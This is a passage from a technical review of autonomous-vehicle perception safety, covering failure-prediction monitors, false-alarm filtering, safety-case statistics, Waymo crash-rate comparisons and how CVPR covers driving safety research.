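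Grouping the points into objects removes most of the false ones, but it also loses real objects. On the test set, the method finds only a quarter of the real objects. This is partly because an object counts as found only if its predicted outline has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. A poorly outlined chair counts as both a miss and a false object, even though the vehicle would be right to brake for it.

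The benchmark also excludes the hardest cases for a fast car, because Nekrasov and colleagues score only objects within 50 metres that return at least five lidar points. A car at 100 km/h needs 78 metres to stop with hard braking, so a perfect score would not show that the car can avoid an armchair on a motorway.

A car needs to detect that something solid is in its path, but it does not need to identify the object as an armchair. One method is to remove the road surface from the lidar scan and treat every remaining cluster of points as an obstacle. Nekrasov and colleagues object that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. The approach can also make a car brake for a drifting plastic bag. Still, it would have detected a full-sized armchair whatever class the network gave it, so it is sensible to use it alongside a learned score.

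### Predicting the detector's misses

A detector can miss a perfectly ordinary pedestrian, and an out-of-distribution score will then have nothing unusual to report. It can also raise an alarm over a strange advertisement that makes no difference to the driving. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, a paper from the same CVPR workshop as *Lost in Fog*, therefore trained a monitor to predict the misses themselves. It works in four steps:

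1. The detector, YOLOv8, processes the image, and the monitor copies its internal features at three scales.
2. DINO, a general-purpose vision model and the predecessor of DINOv2, processes the same image separately.
3. Two small networks turn the results into two lists of 64 numbers.
4. The monitor computes the angle between the two lists. A small angle means that the detector has probably found everyone, and a large one raises an alarm.

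To train the monitor, the team ran the detector on about 58,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection and labelled an image "unsafe" if the detector missed at least one person. They then set the threshold so that the monitor would raise a false alarm on 5% of the safe images.

The detector found 64.3% of the people in all 2,693 test photographs and 84.5% of the people in those the monitor accepted. Selecting images with any of three out-of-distribution scores instead raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Those scores use no examples of the detector's failures, so the comparison favours the new method. A simpler network that used the same labels and both sets of features reached 83.7%, so most of the gain comes from the labels and the second model, and little from the angle.

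The monitor improves the figure by rejecting images, not by finding the people the detector missed, and the detector still misses about one person in six on the images that remain. The label is also coarse, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one distant face in a crowd, so on a busy shopping street the alarm might sound almost constantly.

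The results are much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of images. In rain, snow and fog, which matter for driving, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, removing only about 16% of the misses. Averaged over six collections that also include less relevant images such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion claims 85% on both familiar and new kinds of images, but its results table contradicts this.

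Running DINO next to the detector also takes a lot of computing, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave measuring the delay to future work. They suggest checking only some of the frames. If the monitor checked every fifth frame at 10 frames a second, it could notice a failure up to half a second late, and a car at 50 km/h would travel another 7 metres in that time.

### How much time the car has left

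Suppose the lidar monitor can recognise an armchair from 50 metres away. At 50 km/h the car needs 23 metres to stop if the brakes take half a second to act, which leaves the monitor 27 metres, or 1.9 seconds. At 70 km/h the car needs 41 metres, which leaves less than half a second. Fog reduces this time further. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that bad weather and hidden objects delay detection as well as causing errors.

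The right response depends on what has gone wrong. For an object in the car's path, only braking or steering is fast enough. If a human driver needs 10 seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres first. A handover is better suited to gradual problems such as thickening fog, provided that the driver or a remote operator is available. In the Tesla crashes in poor visibility, the warning came too late for a handover.

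Slowing down is often the best first response, because it shortens the stopping distance while the car gathers more evidence. If the detector can find pedestrians only up to 30 metres away, a car that brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared can go no faster than 43 km/h. At that speed it travels 6 metres before the brakes act and 24 while braking.

If the problem persists, the car has to bring itself to a safer state through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over to the roadside. Pulling over is usually safer for the passengers, but it requires working perception, which the car may no longer have. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Stopping in the lane requires less perception, but on a motorway it can cause a rear-end collision. Developers therefore have to choose a fallback for each type of road and each type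 of failure, and test it with the failure present.

### False alarms and filtering

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. If a remote operator needs a minute to deal with each one, a single car takes up more than half the operator's time. If the car meets a real unknown hazard once in 100 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for every real one, and a supervising driver will soon ignore them all. At the 5% rate that Zimmermann and colleagues used, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds.

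The usual remedy is to raise the alarm only after the monitor detects a problem in several frames. The table assumes that the monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, detects a real problem in 80% of frames, and makes independent errors in each frame. The last column shows how often the alarm is raised within four frames, the longest the car at 70 km/h can wait.

| Rule for raising an alarm | One false alarm every | Average frames until a real alarm | Real alarm within 4 frames |
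|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 100 seconds | 1.3 | 99.8% |
| 2 in a row | 28 hours | 2.8 | 90% |
| 3 in a row | 28,000 hours | 4.8 | 61% |
| 3 of the last 5 | 4,600 hours | 3.8 | 82% |

Requiring detections in three consecutive frames almost eliminates false alarms, but the car at 70 km/h would then brake too late for about four in ten armchairs. Requiring detections in three of the last five frames is a better compromise, because a single missed detection does not restart the count.

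These figures are too optimistic because false alarms cluster, just as misses do. A puddle that reflects the sun for a full second can trigger the monitor in ten frames in a row, which raises an alarm under every rule in the table. If all 36 false frames in an hour came in groups of ten, the car would get 3.6 false alarms an hour with or without the filter, and the filter would only add delay. A developer should therefore measure false alarms per hour on long recordings of ordinary driving rather than calculate them from a rate per frame.

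The car can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one suspicious frame, it might stop accelerating, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It would brake gently after two, and hard only if the lidar also detects something solid in its path.

### Does the planner drive better with a warning?

Research on uncertainty mostly stops at measures such as calibration error or AP. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested what happens when a driving program receives the warning. (CVF lists a later version, by three of the five researchers, among the papers of the 2026 workshop. The numbers here come from the 2025 version.)

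In the CARLA simulator, the researchers trained three programs to drive 150 metres straight ahead behind two cars that kept braking. The programs could only accelerate or brake, and learned by trial and error, with a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. Their input was a small map of the road from above. The researchers trained the first program on correct maps, the second on maps from which they sometimes deleted other cars, and the third on the same faulty maps plus an always-correct signal showing which cars were missing. They tested each program 60 times in every condition. The table shows how often each one reached the end within the time limit and without a collision.

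| Cars missing from the map | Trained on a correct map | Trained on faulty maps, no warning | Trained on faulty maps, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Nearest car ahead | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Both cars ahead | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| All cars | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Changing during the drive | 0% | 58% | 33% |

Training on faulty maps helped a lot when the faults came and went, because the program learned to keep its distance. The warning made the results worse. With changing faults, the third program braked less than the second (57% of the time versus 70%) and kept 29 metres from the car in front instead of 38, but it completed only a third of its drives.

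Grabowsky and colleagues present the outcome more favourably, reporting that the program with the warning adapts to the situation and generally finishes faster while accounting for risks. It does adapt by slowing down when cars are missing from the map and closing the gap when the map is correct. But the shorter times are averages over all drives, including any cut short by a collision.

The experiment does not show that warnings are useless, because the third program had probably not learned to use the signal well. It could have ignored the signal and driven like the second program, yet it earned 16% less reward than the second with changing faults. Another training run might turn out differently, since the team tested only one version of each program. The penalties were also mild. A collision deducted 50 points, as much as the program earned for 10 to 17 metres of progress, although the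 program also lost any reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. A real monitor would be less reliable than this signal, which was never wrong.

For a safety case, a good monitor is therefore not enough, and the developer has to test the monitor, the planner and the fallback together. A requirement for a robotaxi in a town might read as follows (with invented figures):

"If the distance at which the car reliably detects pedestrians falls below 40 metres, the car shall recognise this within 0.5 seconds. Within another 3 seconds, it shall slow to a speed from which it can stop in the remaining distance. It may fail to do so in at most 1 of 1,000 such events. It may brake harder than 2 metres per second squared because of a false alarm at most once in 1,000 hours."

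Neither AP nor FPR@95 measures how long the software takes to notice an unknown object or a perception failure, or how many false alarms it raises per hour. Testers can measure the delay by covering a camera or putting an armchair on a closed track, and the false alarm rate by running the same software for long periods on ordinary roads.

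## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Testing the detector, the monitor and the fallback may produce thousands of pages of results. An assessor, who may work for an authority, an independent body or the developer, has to decide whether those results justify letting the car drive unsupervised. Assessors can rarely repeat the tests, but they can check whether the results support the conclusion, and much of that checking is arithmetic.

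### One branch of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians", and evidence is a record, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. It usually involves dividing a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test.

The table shows an invented branch for a robotaxi that drives in town at up to 50 km/h. Its main claim is that the perception system reports a pedestrian in the car's path before the car is within 30 metres of her, and fails to do so in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. An encounter is one approach to one pedestrian whom the car would hit if it did not brake.

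| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of 1 in 10,000 is strict enough | A calculation from the acceptable number of injuries | The car meets more pedestrians than the team assumed |
| The system meets the limit | Tests with 30,000 encounters and no miss | Most of the encounters come from a few drives |
| The tests resemble the town | A comparison of the test conditions with recordings from the town | The recordings stop before winter |
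| The car notices when conditions are worse than those tested | Tests of the monitor, planner and fallback together | Nobody tested a dirty lens at night |
| The car runs the software that passed the tests | Version records, and tests repeated on the car's computer | The developer retrained the model afterwards |

All five claims have to hold. Even a perfect test result is weak evidence of safety if the limit is too lax, just as the stop-sign detector's good mAP did not show that it met its physical requirements.

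*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a week-long seminar of safety and machine-learning experts. The participants considered it a contradiction to speak of a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component, because safety is a property of the whole system. They wanted developers to attach metrics to requirements instead of components, as the branch above does. They also wanted safety cases to keep up with frequent software releases, but disagreed about how. Some researchers treat the case as a model that a computer can re-evaluate, while others treat it as a document that helps people understand the risk. Under either view, a new version of the detector invalidates at least the second and fifth rows until someone repeats the tests.

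### Where the figure of 30,000 comes from

Suppose that every encounter has the same probability p of a miss and that encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after such a result, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 encounters without a miss, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, because a detector exactly at that limit would pass this test only one time in 20. The factor of 3 between 10,000 and 30,000 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

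The test is also hard on good detectors. One that misses 1 pedestrian in 30,000 is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. A developer can improve its chances by planning a longer test that allows a few misses:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a detector with 1 miss in 30,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37% |
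| 1 | 47,400 | 53% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 74% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 97% |

The developer has to choose the row before the test starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer applies if the team extends the test whenever a miss occurs. Testing many versions also makes a pass less convincing. If 20 versions are all exactly at the limit and each is tested on fresh encounters, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An assessor should therefore ask for the failed tests as well as the successful one.

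Measuring a larger miss rate precisely can also require many samples. For the aircraft sign detector, Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough to measure the error rate to within 0.012 of its true value, with a 0.1% risk that the difference is larger. Because the formula holds for any distribution of the data, it can overestimate the number needed. Pai notes that other methods can need fewer samples if their assumptions hold.

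### Why frames and miles count for less

A team can collect 30,000 frames in under an hour at 10 frames a second, but frames showing the same pedestrian are not independent tests. If each frame shows one pedestrian and each pedestrian appears in 40 frames, the data covers 750 people. Even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/750, or 1 person in 250.

Survey statisticians use an approximation for data that come in groups:

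effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent observations to 1 for identical ones. Pedestrians recorded on the same drive also form a group, because they share the light, the weather and any dirt on the lens. Recording more drives therefore helps more than recording longer ones. With 20 pedestrians per drive and a correlation of only 0.1, 30,000 pedestrians provide about as much evidence as 10,300 independent ones.

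If the robotaxi has one encounter every 100 miles (an invented figure), 30,000 encounters take 3 million miles of driving. If 1% of that driving is in fog, 30,000 encounters in fog would take 300 million miles. For rare conditions like this, developers have to stage encounters on a track or simulate them, and then argue that these resemble real ones.

Assessing the rate of fatal crashes takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the American research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated fleet is no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion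 miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone. Their calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, but manufacturers would want to change it during those 12 years.

### Two sensors that miss the same pedestrian

A developer who cannot collect enough encounters may instead base the safety argument on redundancy. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either one detects the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, both detectors fail in 1 of a million encounters (1/1,000 · 1/1,000).

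That figure collapses if even a few misses have a common cause. With p as the miss rate of each detector and β as the share of misses that have a common cause,

P(both miss) ≈ β · p + ((1 − β) · p)²

If β is 5%, the probability that both detectors miss a pedestrian is about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. That is about 50 times higher than if their misses were independent. Even if β is 1%, both detectors would miss about 1 pedestrian in 91,000.

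It is easy to find single causes that make several detectors fail together. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car. A black coat can absorb laser light and also disappear against a dark road in the camera image. If the labellers overlooked wheelchair users, the camera and laser detectors both learned from the same incomplete labels.

Bad weather makes two detectors more likely to miss the same pedestrian, even if they fail independently within each kind of weather. Suppose 2% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, where each detector misses 4% of pedestrians, and that in clear air each misses about 1 in 5,000. Each detector then misses about 1 in 1,000 pedestrians overall. In fog, both miss 0.16% of pedestrians (0.04²), so across all weather both miss about 1 in 31,000.

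Few published studies measure how often camera, lidar and radar miss the same pedestrian, because benchmarks usually score each detector separately. In the nuScenes-C results described earlier, simulated fog hurt both the camera and lidar detectors, whereas simulated snow hurt mainly the camera detector. This indirectly suggests that redundancy between the two helps less in fog than in snow, but it does not give a value for β.

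Redundancy makes the car safer, but measuring β does little to reduce the testing needed to prove how much safer. If the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, a team needs 100,000 encounters to observe 100 misses. If the lidar detected all 100 of those pedestrians, the upper bound on β is 3%, which gives a joint miss rate of at most 3 in 100,000. The team would get the same bound by ignoring β and counting 100,000 encounters without a joint miss. It can reduce the number of encounters substantially only if it can concentrate on conditions in which one sensor is known to fail.

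### Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Crash statistics avoid the problem of staged encounters because they come from ordinary traffic. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Per million miles, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21.

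Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. It increases the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles.

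Researchers outside Waymo used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test vehicles from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of these crashes to the police. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The mileage still came from Waymo, because companies do not have to publish it.

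| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Pedestrians | 7 injury crashes, about 93 expected | 1 crash; ratio 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclists | 9 injury crashes, about 65 expected | 3 crashes; ratio 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

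The overall reductions in the two analyses are nearly identical, but the human crash rates used to calculate them differ by a factor of 2.5. The difference is larger for San Francisco, where the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in one analysis and 1.27 in the other. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this. Much of the rest probably comes from the areas compared, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area instead of weighting it by where Waymo drives. The reductions for San Francisco alone are 90% and 76%, so the close overall agreement may be partly luck. Both analyses still show a large benefit, which would be hard to explain by the choice of method alone.

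Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing Waymo's cars with average human driving, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers the point about old cars with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which was still under peer review when the company described it. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, though the human drivers in that comparison could still have been drunk or distracted.

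Another reason for the lower injury rate is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82% in Waymo's data. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a fleet safe.

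### What crash rates reveal about perception

These figures are good evidence about the whole vehicle on the streets it served, but much weaker evidence about the perception model, because a crash rate also depends on the planner, the map, the chosen speed, remote staff and other drivers. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car. Better detection of objects ahead would probably have prevented few of these.

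Most misses also cause no crash, because the pedestrian steps back or the detector finds her half a second later. If only one miss in 50 injures someone, seven pedestrian crashes would be compatible with 350 misses. Some of the seven may have happened despite perfect detection, as Waymo says of the crash involving the child in Santa Monica.

Crash rates are more useful for checking the first claim in the safety case, that a limit of 1 miss in 10,000 is strict enough. If the robotaxi again has one encounter every 100 miles, and injures half of the pedestrians it fails to detect, it would injure 0.5 pedestrians per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark is about 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, so this robotaxi's rate would be higher than the average driver's and about 19 times that of Waymo's own cars. To match Waymo, it would need a limit of about 1 in 190,000 and a test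 with about 580,000 encounters. Two detectors with a joint miss rate of 1 in 20,000 would still miss pedestrians nearly ten times too often. The encounter figures are invented, but an assessor can ask the developer for real ones and repeat the calculation.

The fleet figures also pool many software releases. Waymo's cars had about 0.026 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a new release has not doubled this rate would take about 58 million miles without such a crash. According to Infobae, the fleet's total mileage grew by about 50 million miles between Waymo's last two reports, and the company may well have replaced the release before it has driven 58 million. Waymo says that these statistics do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough", and that it decides this through its safety case before each release. It also considers its mileage too small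 to draw a conclusion about deaths.

The comparison leaves out freeways, so it could not have revealed the failures that led to the recalls over closed freeway lanes. It also leaves out cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus, unless the car hits someone.

### Requirements for a model that outputs no objects

If an end-to-end model outputs only a path, the assessor can still test perception indirectly, starting with the car's behaviour. On a closed track, a dummy steps into the road 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car must stop before reaching it. This tests what matters most, but it allows few encounters per day, and a failure doesn't show whether the fault was in perception or in the choice of speed.

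In a simulator, testers can run pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present. The requirement might be that when she is in the vehicle's path, the planned speed falls in time in all but 1 of 10,000 pairs, and that when she is behind a fence, it stays nearly the same. If the plan does not change when she is in the vehicle's path, the model either did not detect her or did not use the information. The results are valid only to the extent that the simulated pedestrian resembles a real one.

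Testers can also train a small network, called a probe, to read pedestrians' positions from the model's internal features. If the probe finds them, the information is present, but the planned path may not depend on it. If the probe fails, the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple. Probes are therefore useful for locating defects but weak as proof of safety. The sentences a vision-language-action model (VLA) generates can also help locate defects, but they are weak proof of safety because editing them often changes the path only slightly.

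The developer can instead add a separate detector that rejects any path leading into a person. The original requirement, with its limit on misses, then applies to this checker. The experts at the seminar considered a similar arrangement promising. They doubted that anyone will be able to verify large neural networks mathematically, but they reported successful experiments with verifying decision-making and path planning, and thought such methods could be used in monitors built around an opaque model. A proof that the checker rejects every path through a detected pedestrian does not cover the pedestrians that its own detector misses. If the checker and the driving model share a camera or the first layers of a network, many of their misses will have a common cause.

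### Judging the vehicle or its parts

Some people would accept only evidence about the whole vehicle. People are injured by what a car does, and a car whose planner receives a perfect object list can still run a stop sign. The UN rules also require assessment of the system as a whole. On this view, requiring an object list would tie manufacturers to an older design and might make the car drive worse, without benefiting pedestrians.

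Others argue that a developer must keep intermediate outputs that others can check. The seminar's participants expected modular or layered designs to make explanations easier than opaque designs do, but they didn't settle how much performance to give up for this. Intermediate outputs also provide far more data. If the car passes 50 visible pedestrians for each one in its way, an object list can be checked for all 51, whereas the planned path gives information mainly about the one. The other 50 are less relevant, but checking them can reveal within days that a new release detects fewer children.

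For approving a new release, the second view is stronger, because nobody can wait 58 million miles to find out whether pedestrian crashes have doubled. But an object list is only good evidence if the car uses it. Some models compute the list and the path side by side from the same features, so the list could be correct without affecting the path. An assessor can test this by deleting a pedestrian from the list and checking whether the path changes. If it doesn't, the list is no better evidence than a probe, and the developer has to rely on paired scenes, track tests or a separate checker.

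When the evidence falls short, the assessor can still approve more limited use, such as driving with a supervisor or at lower speed. At 50 km/h, a car that first detects a pedestrian 30 metres away has half a second before it must brake hard. At 30 km/h it can stop within about 10 metres, which leaves 2.4 seconds, or 24 more frames, to detect the pedestrian.

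## How far the main computer vision conference covers these requirements

Researchers first presented many of the methods described so far at CVPR, some in the main programme and others at its workshops. A main-programme paper usually helps a researcher's career more than a workshop paper, so the topics accepted there influence what researchers work on. The organisers of one workshop argue that the main conference includes too little work on the safety of automated driving. They make two claims, and the evidence for the second is much better.

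### What the organisers claimed

Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving (SAIAD), a workshop of the Computer Vision Foundation, which co-sponsors CVPR, first met in Long Beach, California, in June 2019. The organisers wrote in the workshop's announcement that research on the safety of AI for automated driving was "not well represented by the main focus topics of CVPR". Anyone with a list of CVPR papers could test this claim by counting those on the subject.

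The organisers of a later edition, which still focused on cars, made a narrower claim. They described standardisation as a new field in which AI experts meet safety experts, and expected that it would "hardly be discussed in the main conference". Main-conference papers on fog and stickers, however many there were, would not refute this if none of them dealt with a standard or involved a safety engineer.

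The organisers gave no figures for either claim. They also had an interest in making both, because anyone proposing a workshop has to show that the main programme leaves a gap.

By 2024 the workshop had become CVF's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains (SAIAD)* (2024), and it now covers robotics, aerospace, medicine and rail as well as driving. The wider scope makes it easier to learn from aviation, which has certified safety-critical software for decades, but leaves less room for cars. In 2026 the workshop lasted half a day, and CVPR listed it under "Explainable computer vision" rather than with the eight workshops on autonomous driving, five of which lasted a full day.

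### The topics of CVPR 2026

CVPR 2026 received 16,092 submissions, 24% more than the year before, and accepted 4,089. (The organisers' own figures differ slightly, since CVPR's *Main Conference Program* (2026) also mentions 4,072 accepted papers.) According to CVPR (2026), the five areas with the most submissions were:

- image and video generation
- vision, language and reasoning
- multimodal learning
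- 3D from multiple views and sensors
- medical and biological vision, including cell microscopy

Neither driving nor safety is on this list, although some papers on 3D detection for cars probably belong to the fourth area. CVPR's *Three of the Hottest Topics in Computer Vision Today* (2025) lists much the same leading topics but omits medical vision.

CVPR does not appear to have published the number of papers in each area. The programme data from CVPR (2026) include a topic field for every paper, but the field is blank in the first entries.

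*The Map of CVPR 2026* (2026), an unofficial analysis, gives a rough idea of how many papers address each topic. It covers 5,010 papers, with 4,069 from the main conference and 941 from Findings, a new track for solid papers just below the level of the main programme. A program sorted the papers into 24 clusters by comparing their titles and abstracts, and the map's author then labelled the clusters by hand. The largest clusters have 250 to 350 papers each, or 5% to 7% of the total, and one of them combines vision-language-action models (VLAs) with autonomous driving.

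Some of the papers in that cluster are about robots, so the number on driving is smaller, but some driving papers will have ended up in the clusters for detection or 3D reconstruction. The author describes the labels as helpful approximations. Still, driving is clearly not a marginal subject at CVPR. The average cluster has about 209 papers and the largest has less than twice as many, so ranking outside the top five is weak evidence that driving is neglected.

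The program groups papers with similar wording, so the map can't show how many deal with safety. A paper on pedestrians missed in fog would probably be grouped with other detection papers. Searching the titles for "safe" would also be unreliable. Philion and colleagues' paper on planner-centric metrics doesn't have the word in its title, while "safety" in another title may refer to preventing chatbots from giving harmful answers. By "certification", vision researchers usually mean a mathematical guarantee, such as the radius in randomised smoothing, whereas safety engineers usually mean formal approval.

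A better method would be for two people to read and classify 200 papers picked at random. If 10 of these dealt with the safety of automated driving, the share among all the conference's papers would probably be between 3% and 9%, or roughly 140 to 450 papers. Nobody seems to have published such a count, so the claim about CVPR's main topics has not been strictly tested.

### Main-conference papers on safety topics

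The table lists examples of CVPR main-conference papers on five subjects from earlier sections, with the year each appeared. The right-hand column gives something a safety engineer would still need.

| Subject | Paper | Still needed for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | A test on the complete car, including its memory for signs |
| Planner-centric metrics | Philion and colleagues, 2020 | Evidence that a better score means fewer collisions |
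| Domain generalisation | Choi and colleagues, 2021; Wei and colleagues, 2024; Yun and colleagues, 2025 | A separate result for each city and season in the ODD |
| Corruptions | The benchmark nuScenes-C, 2023 | A pass mark for each kind of weather and each sensor fault |
| Unknown objects | Nekrasov and colleagues, 2025 | The delay before an alarm, and the false alarms per hour |

The paper on stop-sign stickers appeared a year before SAIAD's organisers first complained. A handful of papers over eight years would be few for a conference of this size, but attacks, at least, are now a prominent subject. In 2026 only 141 papers were selected for talks, and one of CVPR's four opening sessions of talks was on "Visual Security". The candidates for awards included a method for detecting whether an image was in a generative model's training data, and another for outlining tumours in out-of-distribution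 medical images.

Neither of those papers is about driving, and research on attacks is often separate from research on driving. In the first Findings poster session in the printed programme, for example, posters 62 to 84 are mostly about attacks and defences, and posters 85 to 114 are mostly about driving and its sensors. This grouping is based on the titles, because the programme has no subject headings. None of the 23 titles in the first group mentions vehicles or driving. Among the 30 titles in the second group, four contain "safe", "robust", "trustworthy" or "risk", but none mentions a standard, a safety requirement or a safety case.

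That is one session at a conference with about 5,000 posters, so it can't be used to estimate a percentage for the whole conference. A paper can also discuss a standard without naming it in the title. One exception to the separation is a CVPR 2026 paper on how vehicles that share perception data can exclude malicious participants, which is included in Papernotes' *AI Safety*, a collection of machine-written summaries.

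SAIAD is also one of several relevant workshops. CVPR (2026) counted 153 workshops in all, and its list includes others on domain generalisation, anomaly detection and explainability. The workshop on adversarial machine learning hosted the contest on driving VLAs that Zhang and colleagues describe. Its proceedings, CVF's *The 6th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2026), contain a paper on common image disturbances and another on using shadows to attack traffic sign recognition.

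The claim about CVPR's main topics is too broad for 2026 if "safety" includes attacks and unfamiliar inputs. It is more plausible if limited to work that tests for these in a car and accounts for the car's speed and braking distance.

### Where AI experts would meet safety experts

The claim about standardisation is harder to dispute, partly because even SAIAD publishes little on the subject. The 11 topics in its call for papers did include standardisation, certification, ethical and legal aspects, and the integration of legal requirements (SAIAD, 2026).

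The proceedings published by CVF contain 12 papers. Judging by their titles, five are about attacks, robustness or distribution shift, three are about uncertainty or predicting a detector's failures, two are about privacy or copied training images, and two are about the design and behaviour of particular networks. Three titles mention driving. None mentions a standard, a law or approval by an authority, though the paper on privacy risks may touch on legal questions.

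The speakers may still have discussed those four topics, and the organisers may have received few papers about them. Earlier editions included at least some work of this kind, such as the work on an aviation standard and pedestrian detection that Feifel and colleagues presented in 2021. The 2025 workshop included a paper on errors in human labels, which matter to anyone who has to confirm a very low miss rate (CVF, *7th Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains*, 2025).

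The call for papers also names 54 people, presumably the reviewers. Six of them work in the car industry, for BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Bosch or Valeo, but nobody is listed with a regulator, a standards body or a testing organisation. The list includes Pavlitska, whose risk assessment of neural networks refers to several automotive standards, but whose paper in the proceedings is about the architecture of segmentation networks.

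Requirements are probably the most important omission. A typical paper on a new detector reports the detector's score and the previous best score. It rarely states what score a car would need, because the researchers have no particular car in mind.

Safety arguments are a poor fit for conference papers. The 12 SAIAD papers of 2026 total 122 pages, or about ten each. Even the safety argument for SMIRK, which has a very narrow ODD, needed 34 items of evidence. A ten-page paper could present one branch of such an argument, but reviewers would have to judge it without the rest.

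Negative results would also help safety engineers, who need to know which monitors and defences failed. Suppose 20 groups try a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. On average, one group will see an improvement, and if only that group publishes, the literature will contain one success and none of the 19 failures. Nobody knows how often this happens at CVPR, because unpublished experiments can't be counted. The study by Grabowsky and colleagues reported mostly negative results in 2025, but SAIAD still accepted a later version.

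### Possible causes

In 2019, SAIAD's organisers wrote that researchers largely neglected the opacity of deep learning and aimed at a "pure increase in performance". This brief explanation is consistent with how researchers use benchmarks, but it leaves open why they use them that way.

Reviewers may prefer new methods and higher scores. Every paper at CVPR 2026 received at least three reviews from a pool of 25,149 reviewers, and area chairs in groups of three made the final decision. CVPR's description of this procedure mentions no preference for novelty. The Findings track provides some indirect evidence. According to *The Map of CVPR 2026*, 19% of all accepted papers went to Findings. The share was 31% for deepfake forensics and 25% for medical imaging, compared with about 12% to 15% for 3D reconstruction and generation, video generation and 3D spatial reasoning. The map describes the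 areas with high shares as "applied, incremental". A preference for novelty could explain this pattern, but so could a larger number of weak papers in those areas. The map gives no figure for driving.

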